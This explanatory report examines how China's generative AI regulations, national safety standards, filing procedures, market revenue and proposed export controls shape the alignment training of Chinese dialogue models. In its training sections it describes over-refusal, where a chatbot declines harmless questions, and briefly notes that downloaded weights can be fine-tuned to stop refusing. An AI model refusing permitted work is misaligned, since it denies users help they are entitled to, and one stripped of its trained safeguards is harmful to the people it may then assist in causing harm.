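# How Chinese rules and the Chinese market shape the alignment of large dialogue models

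## The rules, the filing system and alignment training

A large dialogue model is a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types. Well-known Chinese examples include Baidu's ERNIE Bot, ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. By the end of June 2026, more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used some form of generative AI, according to a count by China's internet information centre reported in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color (*China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*, 2026).

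Alignment is the part of training in which a developer shapes what the model helps with, what it declines, and the tone it uses. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must follow the Interim Measures, the 2023 regulation on generative AI services. Before launch, it must usually submit the model and test results on its answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The rules dictate some alignment choices and only make others cheaper or safer. Developers also do much alignment work for reasons unrelated to the law, such as training a chatbot not to ramble because users anywhere dislike it.

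### How developers align a model

A developer first pre-trains the model on an enormous amount of text. During pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) until the model predicts well how a text continues. The pre-trained model writes fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. It may well respond to a question with a list of further questions, because such lists are common on the web.

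Suppose a user asks a dialogue model how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking all night. The model could advise the user to talk to the neighbour, write down the dates and then go to the building manager. It could also name a poison and a dose, or apologise and decline to discuss the subject. The developer wants the first reply and has several ways of getting it.

In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to many questions of this sort, or correct a model's drafts, and the developer trains the model further to imitate these examples. This works well for tone and format. But good examples are slow to write, and they show only what the model should do, leaving out the harmful answers it should avoid.

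Preference data are quicker to collect because an annotator only has to read two replies to the dog question and record which is better, not write one. The developer can use many thousands of these records to train a reward model, a second model that outputs only a score. It should give the reply about the building manager a high score and the reply about poison a low one. The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The dialogue model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the dialogue model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

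This training depends on the annotators' preferences. If they prefer a polite apology whenever a question looks at all risky, the reward model will score apologies highly and the finished chatbot will refuse harmless questions, such as how to deal with a barking dog. This failure is called over-refusal, and it matters more where a wrong answer can lead the regulator to intervene.

### What the Interim Measures demand

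The regulation has 24 articles in five chapters. The CAC issued it on 10 July 2023 with six other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission (which plans the economy), the National Radio and Television Administration, and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security. It has been in force since 15 August 2023. The lawyer Cai (2023) calls it China's first regulation specifically for generative AI services in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*.

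The Interim Measures had two forerunners, which *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) places at the start of Chinese AI regulation. One, in force since March 2022, covers algorithms that recommend, rank or filter content. The other, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people. Both required providers with influence over public opinion to file their algorithms with the regulator, and the Interim Measures adopted that procedure. An official Q&A, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, gives the motives for the Interim Measures. It quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo to value general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks, and it lists false information, misuse of personal data, data security and bias as problems the technology had already caused.

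Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) sets the content requirements. Anyone who provides or uses these services must uphold core socialist values, the official set that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, and must not generate content that the law prohibits. The prohibitions cover incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harm to national security or the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. Providers must also take effective measures against discrimination, respect intellectual property, privacy and reputation, and make their services more transparent and their output more accurate.

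The April 2023 draft had stronger wording about values than the final text. According to Cai's side-by-side comparison, the draft required generated content itself to "embody" core socialist values, while the final text requires people to "uphold" them and refrain from generating the listed material. Read literally, the final text no longer requires every answer to embody these values. This matters to developers because it is far easier to train and test a model on what it must avoid than on values it should express in every answer. Article 5 still encourages "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content but does not require it.

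Article 17 applies to fewer services than Article 4. It requires providers whose services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), says this depends on a service's functions, specifically whether people can publish, share or discuss its output and whether it could sway opinion or organise people to act. An open chatbot with a sharing button and a comment section probably qualifies, while a drafting tool for one company's engineers probably does not. The provider of a new service that qualifies normally submits the assessment report before launch.

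Article 2 exempts organisations from the regulation if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The April draft had also covered "research and development". Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, see the change as a policy of encouraging innovation. They say it frees developers from most of the compliance burden while a model is still in the laboratory, and helps ordinary companies, which had worried about using AI for their own office work.

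So a laboratory may train a model that would fail every content test, as long as the public cannot use it. A company that plans to release its model to the public has less freedom, because Article 7 covers the data that providers use for pre-training and for "optimization training", the regulation's term for training after pre-training. Such a company has good reason to keep licences and data collection records from the start, before anyone requires it to.

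It is also unclear whether a service sold to businesses counts as offered to "the public". Jincheng Tongda & Neal report two views. One is that a service for specific client companies is not public if access is closed and use is internal only. The other is that a product is public if it is a standard one on sale to any company, or if clients build it into products for outsiders. The regulation has no definition that settles this, and the firm advises against relying on the business-to-business label alone.

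### What changed between April and July 2023

Other changes between the draft and the final text directly affect training. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model could promise, since such models produce fluent but false text. The final text instead requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability. The draft also required providers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data, while the final text requires them to take measures to increase these qualities. Duan and colleagues attribute both changes to industry feedback and the limits of the technology.

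The draft's most specific rule was on retraining. When a prohibited answer came to light, the provider had three months to prevent a recurrence through "model optimization training" or similar means, in addition to filtering. The seven bodies dropped the deadline from the final regulation. Duan and colleagues count this as a relaxation. The timing is looser, but Article 14 still requires a provider who discovers illegal content to stop generating it promptly, to make corrections by measures such as optimization training, and to report to the authorities, a duty that was not in the draft's clause on retraining. Article 14 is the closest the regulation comes to prescribing an alignment method, but it refers only to retraining in general, and none of the regulation's 24 articles mentions RLHF, reward models or preference data.

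The final text also dropped a requirement that users prove their identity and a ban on profiling users from what they type. Duan and colleagues warn that other internet rules may still require proof of identity. The draft had required a security assessment of every public service and set a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for cases that other laws did not cover. For those cases the authorities can now warn, criticise publicly, order corrections and, if the provider refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service.

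Though lenient in parts, the revision added harm to the nation's image to the list of prohibited content and introduced Article 20, on services from abroad.

The Interim Measures refer to other statutes for most penalties, starting with the Cybersecurity Law, so changes to that law matter to AI providers. The legislature revised it on 28 October 2025 and added a clause on AI. According to Mondaq's *China's Key Developments in Artificial Intelligence Governance in 2025*, the clause commits the state to supporting AI technology and stresses ethics and the monitoring and assessment of risks. This puts AI into a statute, which ranks above the Interim Measures. Based on this summary, the clause does not set a test for models or specify how to train them.

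### From technical document to national standard

Engineers cannot directly measure whether a model meets the requirement to "uphold core socialist values". TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's national standards body, translated it into tests. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), released on 29 February 2024, lists 31 safety risks and sets requirements for training data, the model and the running service. Providers going through filing were to assess themselves by the document's methods and submit the report. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the text, observes that developers everywhere would recognise some of the risks, such as biased algorithms, leaked personal data and copyright infringement. Guidance on answering questions about China's political system and history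 is specific to the Chinese internet.

The committee was more explicit about training than the seven bodies had been. When monitoring of a live service finds a safety problem, the provider is to optimise the model "through targeted instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning". Instruction fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning includes RLHF, but the document does not specify whether the reward should come from human preferences. Providers are also to check what users type to "guide the model to generate positive content", which partly restores what the word "embody" would have required in the draft regulation.

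A draft national standard followed on 17 May 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final version, GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. It still lists 31 risks, and it applies a numerical threshold to the model's raw output, before any filter. A company cannot reach that threshold by putting a word filter in front of an untrained model, so alignment is hard to avoid. The standard leaves the method to the developer, but safety must be one of the main criteria during training. It gives fine-tuning on safety annotation data (labelled examples that make answers safer) as an example of a measure that providers may adopt.

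The standard also requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. Over-refusal therefore breaches the standard as well as annoying customers.

The "T" in "GB/T" stands for *tuijian*, "recommended". Under China's Standardization Law, companies must comply with mandatory national standards, whose numbers begin with plain "GB", but the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. The standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory. The safety standard is recommended, so a provider does not break the law simply by departing from one of its clauses.

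In practice, the standard carries more weight than its voluntary status suggests. According to its introduction, it is mainly for services with public opinion properties and supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. Article 17 imposes the binding duty, and the standard gives an official description of a good assessment. A developer could in principle prove safety in some other way, but would then have to persuade officials who already have this standard to judge by. Other recommended standards can gain similar weight. Jincheng Tongda & Neal expect one on AI customer service, in force since September 2026, to serve as a reference in procurement, complaints and consumer disputes, although nobody has to follow it.

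CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter, more detailed requirements to keep personal data and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies replace their models quickly. Their doubt seems justified, since an official would have to reconstruct what went into a model months earlier. It applies less to the tests of output, which anyone with access to the model can repeat.

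Companies subject to the standard helped write it. The preface lists some forty drafting organisations, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant, iFlytek, Kuaishou, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI. Universities also took part, as did state bodies such as the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Several of the same companies had worked on TC260-003, though DeepSeek is listed only on the later document. The list does not show who proposed which clause, but the companies' involvement makes it harder to separate cause from effect. When a developer's practice matches the standard, the developer may have followed the rule, or the drafters may have written down what leading developers were already doing.

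### Filing and registration

Article 17 mentions a security assessment and the filing of algorithms, but not the procedure that companies now call "large model filing", which the CAC developed in practice on the basis of the Interim Measures. Sabio (2026), in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a consultancy that brings foreign software to China, distinguishes three procedures. Large model filing covers the model, its training data, the safety of its output and the controls around the service. Registration covers an application that calls a model already filed. Algorithm filing, which dates from 2022, may apply in addition to either, a combination known in the industry as "double filing".

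Whether a company needs full filing or only registration depends mostly on who controls the model. According to Sabio, a company needs full filing if it has developed its own model, runs an open-source model independently, or changes a model's weights. Registration may be enough if the company sends its users' questions to a filed model through a programming interface (API) and adds only its own prompts. It is often also enough if the company lets a filed model look things up in a company database, though the local office may disagree. An application that calls an unfiled overseas model generally does not qualify for registration. Purely internal tools need neither filing nor registration.

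The scheme affects alignment mainly through fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF both change a model's weights, so a company that trains a filed model on its own examples will probably need full filing instead of registration. No rule forbids this training, but a small company that could get most of what it wants from a well-written prompt has a reason to stop there and leave alignment to the model's maker. Sabio's guide is a consultant's interpretation and describes requirements only as "likely". Practice also varies between provinces.

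A full filing requires the applicant to describe the model's architecture, its training and fine-tuning methods and its computing resources. The applicant must also document where the training data came from and how it was filtered and labelled, and submit a safety assessment with test results. Registration requires less, but the provider of the application remains responsible for its content controls, privacy practices, complaint channels and labels.

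The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal and the Cyberspace Administration of China describe the trigger for filing or registration slightly differently. The firm advises companies to ask first whether a service is public, then to choose filing or registration, and only then to consider public opinion properties, which on its reading determine whether the service needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The Administration's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), ties filing and registration themselves to services with those properties, and directs providers to their local office. The two readings give the same result for an open chatbot but could differ for a narrow professional tool, in which case a cautious company will ask the local office.

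The notice also gives the newest totals. Earlier totals appear in MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and in Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Cumulative total at | Services filed | Applications or functions registered | Reported by |
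|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | MLex |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Sabio |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Companies completed 446 filings and 330 registrations in 2025. In the first ten months of 2026, registrations overtook filings, 520 to 497. This is consistent with a growing number of companies building on someone else's model. The lighter registration procedure may be attracting them, but falling prices for access to good models would produce the same pattern. The totals count services and functions, not models or companies, as ABC Color cautions.

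A provider whose application is already online must display the name and number of the filed or registered service it uses, either in a prominent place or on the product page. According to Mondaq, in July 2024 the internet regulator in Chongqing summoned the operators of two websites that offered generative AI without a security assessment or filing, and ordered them to stop. Unfiled models were among the first targets of a national campaign against the misuse of AI in 2025.

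### How foreign companies reach the market

Article 20 requires the CAC to notify the relevant bodies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that do not comply with Chinese law. Duan and colleagues understand this to include blocking. They add that a Chinese company that builds a foreign model into a public product must itself meet the Interim Measures or face penalties. 解 and 赵 (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that on 31 July 2023, before the regulation took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the licences required by the deep synthesis rules.

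Most foreign companies that do not build foundation models therefore use a Chinese one. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe the in-car assistant of Mercedes-Benz, which uses ByteDance's Skylark model for conversation, navigation and cabin controls, and Volvo's assistant, which combines ByteDance's Doubao with Volvo's own knowledge base to answer questions about buying and maintaining a car. Both completed the procedure in November 2025. (The firm says "filing" for both, although a service that calls an already filed model ordinarily goes through registration instead.) BMW has done much the same with a model from another Chinese supplier. The foreign company can add its own instructions and documents, but it also takes on the Chinese developer's alignment, including how the model tends to answer and when it refuses.

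Siemens instead completed a filing for its own model, Xiaoyu, in December 2025. Apple is also on the CAC's list. Sabio notes that Apple Intelligence was one of seven on-device services whose filings the CAC announced in July 2026, and a 9 November headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports an extension to tablets and laptops. For both the car makers and Siemens, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the foreign group's legal entity in China filed the application and is responsible for what the service generates.

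## What the market pays for

Chinese model developers' customers include car makers that build on Doubao and people who chat on their phones. Businesses and programmers now bring in most of the revenue at Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The two companies' half-year results show which products earn money, and so which abilities a developer has a commercial reason to train.

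### Chat, API access, private installations and coding

A consumer app can reach a huge audience and earn very little per person. MiniMax (2026) reports US$42.6 million in the first half of the year from its consumer products, which include the video generator Hailuo AI. It also reports a cumulative total of more than 300 million individual users. That is about 14 cents per user for the six months, though revenue per active user must be higher because the total is cumulative. The company credits its revenue growth to people using the products more and being more willing to pay. A developer in this business has reason to train for replies that people enjoy, with a friendly tone, a sensible length and few refusals, and companion apps go furthest in this direction.

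An API customer pays for each token, a word or piece of a word, that the model reads or writes. Programmers can switch suppliers fairly easily, and suppliers compete fiercely on price. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot among the rivals cutting prices. Zhipu cut its cost of generating a token by 80% between January and mid-year, according to ifeng's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026). Customers pay for the tokens in a refusal too, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce over-refusal in addition to the reason in the national standard.

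Some clients want to run the model on their own computers. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* reports that Zhipu's half-year revenue from these private installations fell 20.5% to 128.7 million yuan. They were probably more profitable than its cloud services, since Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, fell from 50% to 26.4% as cloud services came to dominate its revenue. These clients mostly need the model to keep to company documents and instructions, and a purely internal system needs no filing.

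The fastest growth seems to come from coding and agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor, and one job can use far more tokens than a chat. Token use on Zhipu's platform rose more than fortyfold in the first half, according to ifeng, and token use at MiniMax in July was 20 times its January level. Neither company reports coding revenue separately. Zhipu's API figure includes its coding services, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*.

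### What Zhipu and MiniMax earn and spend

The table's figures for Zhipu come from ifeng and Ekonomim, and those for MiniMax, other than its loss, come from the company's own results. The loss comes from 卜 (2026), *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. The last row comes from two 2026 Caixin articles, *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* and *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元*.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
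|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan (US$142 million) | US$116.6 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Share from API platform (MiniMax: with other enterprise services) | 86.5% | 63.4% |
| Same share a year earlier | 15.2% | 30.3% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 2.13 billion yuan | US$296.9 million |
| Loss | 2.07 billion yuan | US$358 million |
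| Annual recurring revenue, August | US$1.6 billion | US$800 million |

Both companies spend more than twice their revenue on research. MiniMax says its research spending rose mainly because of the cloud computing it rents for training.

Annual recurring revenue projects current sales over twelve months, so it reflects summer sales more than the full year's. Zhipu's figure implies about US$133 million a month, nearly as much as the company took in during the whole first half. Investors partly believe that jump. According to J.P. Morgan research cited by The Standard, analysts expect revenue of 5 billion yuan for all of 2026, which would require about 4 billion in the second half. But first-half revenue fell about 30% short of analysts' average forecast, according to Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026).

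卜 reports that MiniMax earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China. The Chinese content tests were not written for customers there. But that share is shrinking. Mainland revenue grew more than fivefold in a year, from US$8.6 million to US$45.7 million, so a successful filing is now worth more to MiniMax.

Coding also competes with alignment for resources. According to Ekonomim, Zhipu says it improved the coding and agent abilities of its GLM-5.3 model through post-training alone, without changing the base model. Post-training, the stage after pre-training, is also where a developer makes a model polite or careful, so coding and alignment can draw on the same engineers, annotators and processors.

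American restrictions could increase the pressure on this stage. Since 19 November, a US Commerce Department rule has limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in the Business Times based on unnamed sources, describes delays to Zhipu's next flagship, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. Zhipu has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing.

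The same report attributes part of Zhipu's delay to American safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects those safeguards to hurt post-training first, and the computing limits to hurt the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. If he is right, Chinese developers will have to get more of their progress from post-training while losing a cheap source of data for it. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model.

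### A month's budget: annotators or coding problems

A hypothetical developer has 600,000 yuan for one month of post-training. All figures in this example are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The developer has two possible plans, and both spend half the money on computing and half on paying people.

In the first plan, the developer hires 20 annotators at an assumed 15,000 yuan each to compare pairs of answers. If each annotator compares 20 pairs an hour, seven hours a day, for 21 days, together they make 58,800 judgements. If two people judge every pair, and the developer keeps only the assumed 75% on which they agree, it has 22,050 preference records at the end of the month. It then trains a reward model on them.

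In the second plan, six engineers, at an assumed 50,000 yuan each, prepare coding problems with automatic tests. Assuming each engineer prepares 20 problems a day, they finish 2,520 in 21 days. The dialogue model writes programs, a computer runs the tests, and the model receives the reward when a program passes.

The engineers produce far fewer items than the annotators, but more dependable ones. A well-written test checks directly whether the program works, while a reward model only estimates what the annotators would have preferred. The developer can also reuse the tests on its next model, but preference records become less useful as the model's answers differ more from the ones the annotators compared.

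Now assume that coding customers pay this developer 10 million yuan a month and chat users pay 1 million. Suppose the coding plan would raise coding revenue by 5%, or 500,000 yuan a month, while the labelling plan would raise chat revenue by 15% and coding revenue by 1%, or 250,000 yuan in total. The developer should choose the coding plan. Labelling would have to raise chat revenue by 40% to match it.

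Filing can reverse the choice. Suppose the developer has not yet launched in mainland China, expects another 4 million yuan a month in revenue from the public there, and gives its model a 70% chance of passing the safety tests. If a month of comparisons devoted to safety would raise that chance to 90%, the expected gain is 20% of 4 million, or 800,000 yuan, for each month of revenue at stake, which makes paying the annotators the better choice.

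Once the model has passed, another month of this labelling brings in little extra money, so the developer goes back to coding. On these assumptions, the rules secure a minimum of safety work, and customer demand determines what further training the developer does. The example leaves out the cost of a scandal after launch, which could justify more safety work. It also treats the two plans as alternatives, though most developers would mix them. No automatic test can grade advice about a neighbour's barking dog, so any company that sells chat still needs a person or another model to judge such answers.

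### Why developers give their weights away

Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all published open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each token. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes this as trading revenue for trust, brand recognition and users around the world. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that publication also encourages outside programmers to build on a model. These benefits may be worth more than the lost fees to a company that few foreign buyers know.

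Users gain control over cost and their own data. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that they can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it for particular tasks, subject to the licence. They don't necessarily receive the training data. Developers may recover some of the lost revenue through partners. According to Ekonomim, Zhipu is considering deals in which foreign cloud companies host its open models and share the income.

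For alignment, it matters whether a behaviour is trained into the model or added by the service around it. Suppose a provider's website blocks every reply that names a poison for the neighbour's dog. The block is a separate program on the provider's servers, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get it. They do get any refusals the developer trained into the model, along with any habits it learned in order to pass Chinese content tests, such as how it answers questions about politics, even if they live in Brazil.

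The national standard's test of raw output therefore measures roughly the part of a model's safety that remains after someone downloads it. Passing the test does not guarantee that the behaviour lasts, because users can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. When Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a correction, the provider can retrain the model behind its own service and publish a new version, but it cannot change or disable copies that users have already downloaded.

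This makes removing an ability more attractive than training a model to refuse to use it. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive hacking skills and better defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. A month earlier, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. According to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026), Xiaojian Li, founder of the security company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving offensive material out of the training data balances cost and effectiveness well.

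Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to an export proposal that the Chinese government published in October. The link is plausible but hard to prove. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, before the proposal was published, and had already reviewed the model's security and warned organisations of weaknesses in their systems. But officials had begun preparing the proposal in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), so developers may have known about it in advance.

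### The export proposal of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). By the count of the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the ministries would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

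The proposed bans cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. The licences would cover, among other things, the central technology of frontier models. This includes the weights, source code, architecture and training methods. A model falls under that entry if it meets any one of three tests:

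- training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten

ChinaTalk uses figures from the research group Epoch AI to estimate which models the tests would have applied to on 20 October. No released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that. Four models had passed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Many Chinese models activate only a small part of their network for each token, which saves computing but leaves the parameter count high, so the parameter test matters more to Chinese developers than the computing test. A company could design a model to stay just below the limit.

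The ranking test is vaguer because the ministries name no ranking body. A top-ten place for overall performance, particular skills, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency might be enough. In theory, a developer could make its model subject to the controls by making it unusually safe, though a model good enough for such rankings would probably qualify on performance anyway.

A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", a class below core data. The Straits Times combines this condition with the size and ranking tests, but the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats them as independent, and its clause-by-clause account is the better source. According to the firm, a developer is exempt from this entry if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the total and other conditions are met, including that the model's output does not reproduce the data. A filter would not guarantee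 this for a model sent abroad as a file, so the developer would have to clean the data or train the model not to repeat them.

Whether the export controls apply would also depend on how a model reaches foreign users. Shivam reports that the commerce ministry has said access through an API, a website or an app would fall outside the controls. Installing a covered model abroad would count as an export. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and new open-source releases would get automatic licences. The state newspaper Global Times describes these as approval on filing in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026). In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute questions whether the licences will be mere paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. If approval became slow or uncertain, developers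 would have another reason to sell access through their own servers, where their filters still apply.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Exporters of any listed technology must now register before they transfer ownership abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take ownership or control of it. The ministry can add cases, and exports already under way must also be registered. This export registration is separate from the CAC's registration of applications. Within a week, according to etnet, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account's assurance that companies could carry on "as usual". State media had an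 interest in calming the industry, and two quick approvals are weak evidence of how officials will treat a model above the thresholds.

The public could comment until 15 November. Two days later, Global Times confirmed that the consultation had ended and still described the catalogue entries as proposals. On 20 November, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) advised that export registration was in force but that the range of technologies and activities it covers remained unsettled.

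If the ministries adopt the thresholds, a developer might keep a large model behind its own service and release a smaller or less capable one for download abroad. It would then have to align both, or align one and hope the behaviour carries over to the other. Only the version offered to the mainland public would need to pass the filing tests. Researchers who downloaded the other version could not assume that their findings applied to the chatbot people use in China.

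## Preparing training data and annotators

The filing tests cover a model's answers, but the company filing it must also account for what went into the model. TC260's national standard sets these duties. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued two companion standards on the same day in April 2025, GB/T 45652-2025 on training data and GB/T 45674-2025 on annotation. Annotation is the work of writing, labelling and ranking examples for a model to learn from. Like the national standard, both companion standards are recommended, not mandatory.

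### Choosing and filtering data

Before collecting any data, the company takes a random sample from each proposed source, such as a website, data vendor or open dataset, and checks it for 29 of the standard's 31 risks. (The other two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in specialised services.) If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not collect data from that source. After collection, it samples the data again and must not train on it if the content exceeds the same limit.

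The company must then filter the remaining data using keyword lists, classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories), manual checks or other methods. In the assessment that follows, people check at least 4,000 random items from each medium, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software also checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must be free of those risks.

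A random sample of 4,000 items can give a precise estimate even for a corpus of billions, because precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. If 5% of a corpus is bad, reviewers should find about 200 bad items, give or take 14, and the limit is 160. Such a corpus would pass well under 1% of the time, provided the company draws the sample honestly and the reviewers recognise the risks. However, a corpus of a billion documents could pass both checks with prohibited content in tens of millions of them, so a model may well have been trained on material that its developer must later train it not to repeat.

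The company must also show where its data came from. It needs licences for open datasets, contracts and supporting documents for purchased data, and collection records for anything it gathered itself. It may not collect pages whose owners have blocked web crawlers. An assessor checks at least 1,000 self-collected items for records and 100 items for signs that the owner had refused collection, and the company fails if even one item is bad.

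GB/T 45652-2025 requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, so Chinese text, for instance, could come from at most 100 sources. If each website counted as a source, as in the national standard, no ordinary web crawl could comply. The drafters probably meant kinds of source, such as websites, vendors and users, which fits the wording of the assessment method better.

A company that uses foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data in the same batch, but none of the standards gives a ratio. "Foreign" refers to where the data came from, not its language, so English documentation from a Beijing software company is domestic. Data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan counts as foreign. A developer training a coding model on foreign code therefore needs to include some domestic material, but cannot know in advance how much will satisfy an official.

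These requirements became stricter during drafting. SAMR's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), the draft of the training-data standard, had no 5% limit, no 1% minimum and no clause on foreign data. It also let assessors use as few as 100 samples for several checks that require 1,000 in the final text.

### Two kinds of annotation

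Annotators must take a course on the law, the labelling rules, the tools and content checking, then pass an examination before they start work. The company must retrain and re-examine them periodically. The person who labels the data in a task may not also review it.

The standard separates examples that teach a model to do tasks from safety annotation data, and the company needs separate written rules for each. If an annotator writes a good answer to the question about the neighbour's barking dog, the example is task data. If the question is instead which poison leaves no trace, and the annotator writes a reply that declines and suggests going to the building manager, the example is safety data.

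For task data, people check a sample of every batch. The company must have the data relabelled if they find inaccurate content and discard the batch if they find illegal content. For safety data, a person must approve every item. Under the annotation standard, the whole batch is void if more than 5% of the safety items fail.

The distinction depends on an example's purpose, which leaves the developer some freedom. The good answer to the innocent dog question makes the model more useful, but it also teaches the model not to refuse, which could count as a safety purpose. Classing it as task data avoids the full review. A company with many borderline examples has a reason to class them this way, but it risks losing a batch if a spot check finds anything illegal.

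The annotation standard also influences the model's answers. It requires safety rules to guide annotators toward replies that steer the user in a positive direction. In its example about pirated software, the model declines, cites the Copyright Law and suggests buying the software or using a free, legal alternative. For task data, a distinctive personal style counts as a defect unless the task requires it, so a developer of companion chatbots should write that exception into its rules.

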